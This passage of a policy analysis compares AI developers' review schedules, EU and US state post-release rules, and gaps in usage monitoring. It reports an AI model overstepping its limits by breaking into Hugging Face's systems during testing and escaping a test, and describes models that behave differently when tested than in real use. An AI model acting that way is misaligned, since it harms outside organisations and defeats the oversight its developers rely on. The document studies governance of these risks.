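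Separately, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. A Risk Report published on time with every required heading and signature could pass even if the evaluations behind it were half as thorough as the previous year's.

### What sets off a review elsewhere

OpenAI's early promises tied reviews to triggers. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate its most advanced models each time effective compute doubled during training. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates that version to December 18, 2023. A Preparedness team ran the evaluations, and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the team's work. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article, the chief executive appointed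 the group's members for one-year terms, and the board was at the top of the hierarchy.

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The 2025 revision replaced these figures with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly".

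A new model with sixteen times the effective compute of the last would reach four checkpoints under OpenAI's 2023 rule, two under Anthropic's 2024 rule and one under Google DeepMind's. Once the company releases the model and stops training it, the model reaches no further checkpoints, however many people use it. A compute-based rule is a reasonable way to catch new abilities during development, but it doesn't set a date for reviewing a released product.

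Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, bases its requirements on deployments and two levels of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as able to open new ones. A system that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI planned to use automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, to keep up with frequent model updates, and that new data could reopen an earlier assessment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

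On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after deployment, and can draw on monitoring after release and incident investigations. This wording allows later reviews but does not schedule them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions a formal review at least every 12 months, but that review is of the framework document, and OpenAI could complete it without testing any models.

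By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as well. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had largely drawn up in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had also recently discovered that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If that share is fixed, the overhead grows with the amount of computing OpenAI monitors, unlike staff time on a periodic review.

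OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes an earlier checkpoint, requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI aspired to make these documents safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare, but was still writing the framework for them.

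OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely while staff use it. During external deployment, it tries to prevent both misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model on a large scale.

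Testing a model during internal deployment is better than waiting until just before release, because staff may already be relying on a powerful model months before the public sees it. But public release is the last stage, even if the model stays on sale for two years. After release, OpenAI relies on monitoring, safeguards and incident response. These may work well, but a problem has to appear before anyone reconsiders whether the product is acceptable.

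Meta and xAI have promised less about timing. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, mentioned earlier, ties repeat evaluations to the end of a model's training. In February 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, published a draft framework and said it would release a revised version within three months, but the revision took about six.

| Framework | Clock interval | Compute or capability trigger | What is covered | Who decides |
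|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | 6 months of accumulated improvements; 3 months before October 2024 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Dangerous capabilities | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, 3.4 (2026) | 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; 30 days for a significantly riskier internal one | All public models and some internal ones | Same two; board and trust as well if marginal risk is central |
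| OpenAI, beta (2023) | No fixed period | Every doubling of effective compute in training | Frontier models | Company leaders, under the board |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | No fixed period | High or Critical capability | New or updated deployments that might reach a threshold | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | 12 months, for the document only | Material change in capability, or a riskier integration | Cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Company leaders |
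| Google DeepMind (2024) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold rise in effective compute | Frontier models | Internal councils |
| Meta (2025) | No fixed period | Model nears or completes training | Frontier models | Senior managers |

Of the frameworks in the table, only Anthropic's current one sets a calendar interval for reviewing every model in public use, so outsiders can tell when Anthropic is late. Other developers may review their products just as often without having promised to.

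### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A developer can keep to its review dates and still change what it will do about a bad result. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have had to wait, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

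Anthropic's argument is the collective action problem from the previous section. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

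Three clauses in version 3.4 conditionally restore part of the old pledge. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

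These clauses fit the theory fairly well. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more care when its lead is larger, and the first clause makes this a promise. The second clause resembles conditional cooperation. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer that kept up thorough reviews while its rival cut them earned 0. A company that promises care only if others are careful avoids that result, and its promise may encourage others to make the same one.

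They don't cover the case where commercial pressure is probably strongest, a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. In that case, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause. If it goes ahead because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, and the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and explain how it used the comparison. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve. The published comparison gives outsiders something to criticise but doesn't prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

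The main objection is that such clauses bring competitive pressure into the safety policy. Under the old pledge, a rival's carelessness did not change the safeguards Anthropic had to provide, but now it can release Anthropic from a promise to delay. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. A company under pressure to launch could honestly conclude that the evidence is unclear.

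Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a similar clause, under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition matters most, because without it two companies could take turns citing each other as a reason to do less. Even with it, OpenAI could lower its requirements in steps, as long as its safeguards stayed somewhat stronger than those of its least careful rival.

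People disagree about the dropped pledge partly because they differ on whether it was ever a firm promise. One commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of the pledge in his criticisms of the company. According to Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of costly decisions that included delaying its Mythos model.

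The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. It thought the new Risk Reports were valuable, though they still depend largely on the company's own reporting. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That concern seems justified, because a promise that depends on rivals' standards is worth less if those standards fall.

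Companies can do more than they have promised. Anthropic's autumn delay to its next model, for example, did not come from any of the three clauses. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it for research that improves later ones. He wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days, because he doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough when one careless company can endanger the public.

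OpenAI's leaders make a similar case for common standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they said such standards would keep careful developers from losing out, and that OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The argument could be right even though it suits companies that would rather not slow down alone.

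None of Anthropic's three clauses allows it to postpone a Risk Report because a rival is catching up. If competition weakens these reports, it will more likely do so by making them less thorough or by loosening the thresholds Anthropic uses to judge its models.

### Checking practice against the text

Anthropic changed two of those thresholds between the February and August reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* compares the wording of the threshold for novel weapons. That threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic wrote that its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Such models might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording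 better matches the threat it is concerned about, and it may be right, since a threshold that every advanced model crosses doesn't help anyone decide what to do. But a reader who saw only the August result would not know that the standard had changed.

Anthropic publishes a changelog and keeps old versions of its dated safety goals, which makes this kind of comparison possible. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a February 2026 goal to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on October 6. Because the original text is still there, readers can check that the company did not make the goal easier along the way, but they have to rely on Anthropic's word that the method performs that well.

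Outsiders can't check most promises about reviews unless the developer reports whether it kept them. Anyone could see that xAI's revised framework was late, because xAI had promised to publish it. But evaluations happen inside a company, and the public knows that Anthropic's were three days late in 2024 because Anthropic said so. A developer that never reports a missed deadline may be punctual, may keep poor records, or may have set an interval so long that it can't miss the deadline.

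Outside reviewers can learn more, but the developer usually controls what they may repeat. After METR's work in November, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company made the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on how well Anthropic is following its own policy.

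Outsiders will be able to see whether Anthropic publishes its third Risk Report by February 14, 2027. But version 3.4 does not require the company to publish the figures they would need to tell whether its staff spent as many hours on this report as on the second, or ran as many tests per model.

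## What laws and codes require after release

Anthropic can change the deadline it set for its next Risk Report, but a company can't change a law so easily, and a regulator may be able to punish it for missing a legal deadline. The European Union and three American states now have rules for developers that continue to apply after a model goes on sale. Some deadlines follow the calendar, some follow an event such as an accident or an update, and some come from a plan the developer writes itself. Most of the calendar deadlines are for reviewing or sending documents, and very few are for reassessing a model.

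### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. These companies must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains the detailed timetable for these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to comply with the Act.

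Before a signatory sells a model, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the signatory explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Writing down these triggers in advance makes it harder for the signatory to explain away a bad result later.

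After release, the developer must monitor the model, including inside its own products. The Code lists methods to consider, such as collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find faults, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy, but it doesn't specify how much use the developer must examine. The developer must also run lighter tests at points it chooses, which it can define by time, computing power or how many people have access. In most cases it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

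A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. New tools, a material change in how people use the model, a near miss or the invention of better tests can be grounds. The signatory then has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. If the signatory caused the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must complete a full reassessment before it puts the new version on the market.

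A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already shown to be safe.

Under this rule, a developer that releases a much more capable model every five months might never owe a scheduled update, because each model would stop being among its most capable before six months had passed. Customers may keep using the older models for years. The AI Office could prevent this by reading "most capable" broadly, but if it reads the term narrowly, competition that speeds up releases would lead to fewer scheduled reviews.

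Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt, signatories must also assess whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The assessment must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.

The AI Office receives Model Reports with almost no redactions. The reports include the test results, how the developer ran the tests, what resources its testers had, and a log of changes since the last version. The office could therefore compare the depth of two successive reviews, which the public usually can't do.

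Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The developer must report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

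The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a breach begins on June 1 and the developer learns of its model's involvement on June 21, a report on June 26 is on time. Slow detection therefore doesn't violate the reporting deadline, although it may suggest that the monitoring was inadequate.

### High-risk systems

Article 72 of the AI Act covers a different group of products, "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. The company that sells such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a monitoring plan. Article 72 sets no common interval, so the company's plan largely determines how often anyone reviews the data. National authorities do most of the checking of high-risk systems, whereas the AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to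 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

These duties were due to start in August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal to delay them until as late as December 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the final amendment set a start date of December 2, 2027, with a later date of August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

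### The American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must publish any changes to it within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that before developers release or modify a model, they must publish a report on its capabilities and risks.

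SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Read literally, the schedule applies to sending summaries, not to assessing the risk.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Under this narrow definition, a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first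 rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same template but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to the software vendor Airia, that law also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

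Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, put the first audits in 2027. It also reports that developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report, send copies to the state, and keep the full text for five years after they retire the model.

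Like the yearly check that Anthropic already commissions, this audit covers compliance and not whether a model's risks are acceptable.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who should do safety checks on AI. SB 813 proposed having state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Unlike the Illinois law, neither bill as introduced required large developers to have a yearly audit.

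Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so a company that skipped a check would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

| Duty | Interval or deadline | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
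|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: update Model Report | 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions; before a deliberate material change; "reasonable" time after other triggers | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | August 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Code: assess framework | 12 months, or sooner if in doubt | AI Office | Same | Same |
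| EU Code: report serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after becoming aware | AI Office and national authorities | Same | Same |
| EU Article 72: monitor high-risk systems | Continuous, under the company's plan | Mostly national authorities | Fines under national rules | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| California SB 53: review framework | Yearly; changes public within 30 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
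| California SB 53: send internal-use summaries | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Same | Same |
| California SB 53: report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Same | Same |
| New York RAISE Act: review framework and report incidents | Yearly; 72 hours | State regulator and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
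| Illinois SB 315: report incidents | 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: independent audit | Yearly | Outside auditor and Attorney General | Same | January 1, 2028 |
| White House Accord: controls and external auditor | No legal deadline | Auditor and board committee | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

### One model's first year

Suppose a developer releases its most capable model on January 1, 2027, in the EU and all three states. It has signed the Code, earns more than $500 million a year, and lets its own staff use the model. On March 15 it releases a new version with further training and tools that let the model operate a user's computer. The following deadlines then apply:

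- **December 18, 2026:** The developer must have approved its EU safety framework, two weeks before release.
- **January 1:** The AI Office receives the Model Report, or an interim version if it allows the developer up to 15 more business days. The developer also publishes the reports that the states require at release.
- **March 15:** Before the new version goes on sale, the developer completes a full EU reassessment and updates the Model Report. It also publishes new state reports.
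- **April 14:** If the developer changed its safety framework on March 15, this is the last day to publish the new text under California law.
- **Every three months:** California receives a summary of any assessments of internal use, unless the developer has chosen another schedule.
- **September 15:** The next six-monthly Model Report update is due, unless an exemption applies.
- **Once during the year:** The developer reviews its California and New York frameworks, on dates that depend on when it last reviewed them.
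- **January 1, 2028:** The 12-month EU framework assessment is due, and the audit requirement in Illinois begins.

Article 72 would affect few people in this example. It would apply to a company that, after December 2, 2027, launched a new hiring tool that used the model. An incident could trigger reporting deadlines at any time, and these would differ between the EU and California. If the developer learned on June 1 that its model had caused a serious data breach but no injuries, it would have to tell the AI Office by June 6 but might not have to tell California.

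September 15 is the only date on this list that could make the developer reconsider a model it hasn't changed, but the developer can skip that update if nothing about the model has changed since March. If the number of users had quadrupled, the best interval between reviews in the earlier inspection model would be half as long. Under the Code, a material change in use can trigger an update, but the six-month rule doesn't count growth in use as a change to the model. The developer would have to decide for itself that four times as many users was "material".

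### Fixed dates or triggers

Fixed dates are easy to check. If a report is due on September 15, the regulator knows on September 16 whether it is late, without knowing anything about the model. Reports that cover equal periods are also easier to compare. The developer has less room to postpone a review for commercial reasons, because the review can start without the developer admitting that something is wrong.

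Fixed deadlines can miss changes in risk. A model may change little for five months and then gain powerful new tools a week after its review. Frequent deadlines can also encourage hurried work, which is the reason Anthropic gave for extending its own interval. Triggers deal with this better because they direct effort to where the risk has changed. The Code's list of triggers is sensible and includes near misses and changes in use that a rule based on training would not catch.

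But the developer usually decides whether a trigger has occurred, and it has something to lose by deciding that one has. Words such as "material" and "reasonable grounds" give it a lot of discretion. Small updates are a particular problem. If a developer improves a model by 4% a month, no single update may seem material, but after a year the model is 60% better. The Code's wording could cover the total change if the developer compares the model with the one in its last report rather than last month's version.

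Triggers also depend on monitoring. A company that looks at less of its traffic finds fewer problems, so it has fewer grounds for a review. A review scheduled for a fixed date is due however much the company monitors.

A simple calculation suggests combining scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by changes in risk. If a developer thoroughly reviews a deployed model every six months and has no triggers, the next review comes an average of 13 weeks after a change that makes the model riskier, assuming such changes happen at random times. If the developer also recognises 80% of these changes at once and reviews the model immediately, the average delay falls to 2.6 weeks. If commercial pressure makes it recognise only 40%, the average delay triples to 7.8 weeks, but the schedule still limits any delay to six months. With triggers alone, the other 60% of changes might never get a review.

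The Code requires both triggered and scheduled reviews, but its exemption for unchanged models weakens the scheduled ones. A developer that fails to notice a dangerous new tendency in its model will probably also believe that the model hasn't changed, so the same mistake can prevent both reviews. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since fully reassessing an unchanged model may waste money. A better rule might require a short round of new tests before a developer can claim the exemption, and count a large rise in the model's use as a change.

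### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can, among other things, demand documents, access models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A spokesman said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

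So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Among other things, the Commission asked leading developers how they monitor models after release, so it may soon know more about that monitoring than any outsider has so far.

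The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The models in the summer's hacking incidents were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagrees and argues that the Act applies once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a developer might not have to report an incident to the EU when the model involved hasn't been released, however much harm it did.

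On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about these incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked a full picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Short reporting deadlines can't help much with incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

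Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. News reports had already called the inquiry an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step. The AI Office may also be understaffed. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

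The main US case so far doesn't appear to rely on the new AI laws. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state's claims are for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on them yet. Relying on older laws would fit the criticism that SB 53 didn't cover the attack.

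OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends the law as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims, but also calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Two days after suing OpenAI, California published recommendations for new legislation that include continuing oversight requirements for developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

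## How much is monitored and what outsiders can check

Anyone writing a new rule on continuing oversight needs to know how much of the use of AI systems developers already monitor. Developers publish few figures on this, and most cover only one part of the business. A company can monitor 99.9% of one kind of traffic and none of another, and OpenAI's 2026 disclosures describe a situation close to this.

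### What the figures cover

In March 2026, IT Brief UK reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic from coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff remained outside the company's monitoring. Coding agents are programs that write and run code over many steps. The figure did not include ChatGPT's customers, or agents that OpenAI was still training or testing.

On August 18, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. It had concentrated on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work. The March figure may well have been accurate, but no one could have learned of this gap from it.

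OpenAI then widened its monitoring in two steps. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After August 7, when it decided that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it also required monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools. Neither requirement covers work without tools, and the first doesn't cover weaker models.

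OpenAI's November statement on managing frontier risk covers the kinds of harm the company monitors for. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. OpenAI therefore relies more on real-time monitoring during internal deployment, and gives priority to detecting attempts to get round security restrictions, steal data or send sensitive information to the wrong place. These are mostly dangers to OpenAI's own systems. If a model gave an employee bad medical advice, the conversation could count as monitored even though nobody was looking for that kind of harm.

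In the same statement, OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This doesn't include the time it takes to detect a problem, which could be days.

In its published Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of keeping comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and for misconduct by staff or models. How much this would cover depends on which activities Anthropic considers critical. Customers' conversations are not development activities, so Anthropic could fully meet the goal without monitoring more of the public's use.

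| Disclosure | Denominator | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026: more than 99.9% monitored | Traffic from internal coding agents | Customers' use, and agents in training or testing |
| OpenAI, August 2026: all monitored | Training by reinforcement learning and evaluations, with tools, for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Weaker models and work without tools |
| OpenAI, August 2026: all monitored | Uses of Astra with tools | Uses of Astra without tools |
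| OpenAI, August 2026: about 20% extra computing | Inference that OpenAI monitors | Inference that it doesn't monitor |
| Anthropic, roadmap goal: all recorded | "Critical" AI development activities | Customers' use, and any activity Anthropic considers less than critical |

None of these rows gives the share of the public's conversations that a developer monitors, which is the number most relevant to a safety review after deployment.

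### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20%, the figure in the table, to the inference it monitors, with large differences between kinds of work. Inference is the computing a model does to produce its output. A company that monitors a tenth of its inference would therefore use about 2% more computing for inference overall, and one that monitors all of it would use about 20% more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the figure reflects internal research, so it is weak evidence of how much computing it takes to monitor ChatGPT.

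The estimate would also be a poor way to detect a decline in monitoring, because it is a ratio. A company that halved the amount of work it monitored would halve its spending on monitoring, so it could still truthfully report an overhead of 20%. An outsider would also need to know the total inference to notice the change.

A company short of computers has a reason to cut the computing it uses for monitoring, because machines used for monitoring can't serve customers at the same time. In the earlier inspection model, the lost revenue would count as part of the cost of a review, and it would rise with the price customers are willing to pay. But the computing needed to monitor a constant share of use grows roughly in line with use. Revenue does too if customers pay by use, so a growing company can probably afford to keep that share constant.

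Human reviewers are harder to add. Suppose that a developer handles ten million conversations a day and its software passes one in every 10,000 to a specialist, who spends 15 minutes on it. That takes 250 hours a day, or about 36 specialists working seven hours each. If use quadruples, the company needs 143. It may not find that many people who can judge whether a question about a virus is dangerous, and its rivals will want to hire them too. It could instead reduce depth by giving each case less than four minutes, or reduce coverage by passing on only one conversation in 40,000. Either would be slippage unless the risk had fallen or the software had become better at choosing cases.

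### Use that developers can't see

More money would not remove every limit on coverage, because some limits exist for good reasons, most clearly privacy. IT Brief UK reports that in OpenAI's internal coding deployments, staff see only the interactions that the software has marked as problematic. This keeps colleagues from reading employees' ordinary work, but it also makes it harder to judge how many problems the software missed.

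Customers have stronger claims to privacy than employees do. Some businesses, such as hospitals and law firms, want contracts under which the developer deletes their data soon after the model answers, or never stores it. The developer can still run automatic checks while the model is working. But if the developer learns of a new kind of misuse in June, it can't search conversations from March for earlier cases.

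Other companies' platforms create a similar problem. Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which may hold the records itself. The developer may then know how much customers used its model without knowing what for. Suppose half of a model's use takes place in the developer's own app, and the developer monitors all of that and nothing else. It could truthfully say that it monitors every conversation in its app, but its coverage of the model would be 50%.

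The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, doesn't know how many conversations people have with the model, so it can't calculate what share of them is monitored. The developer can count downloads, but one download might lead to no conversations or to millions. After release, it has to depend mainly on tests, public reports and what the companies that host the model are willing to share.

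Because internal use is easier to monitor, developers may rely on it too heavily as a guide to what happens elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 3, 2026, warns that findings from the company's internal use may not apply to other settings, because that use reflects how its researchers work. Rare failures also take a long time to observe, and models are difficult to compare when the users and tasks have changed in the meantime.

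OpenAI has some evidence that observing real use adds to what tests can show. It recently studied models that tended to think about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows somebody is watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped somewhat in choosing the safer of two models. But they were misleading about how often either would misbehave.

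One compromise is to take real conversations, remove details that identify the user, and have several models continue from the same point. This keeps the tasks constant, so the comparison is fairer. But a model may detect that the situation is artificial, and the developer can use only conversations that its privacy policy allows.

### Clio

Anthropic's Clio study, published in December 2024, is a more ambitious attempt to learn from private conversations. Clio uses Claude to extract the main features of each conversation, such as its topic. It then groups similar conversations, describes each group, and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts see the groups and their sizes without having to read the conversations. Clio also leaves out private details and drops groups that represent too few people.

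The researchers ran Clio on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude. Coding, writing and research were the most common broad uses. They also tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic also used Clio to find groups of accounts that were misusing Claude in a coordinated way, to look for unexpected problems when it launched new features, and to check its other safety monitoring. The checks found some false alarms in that monitoring, including conversations about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

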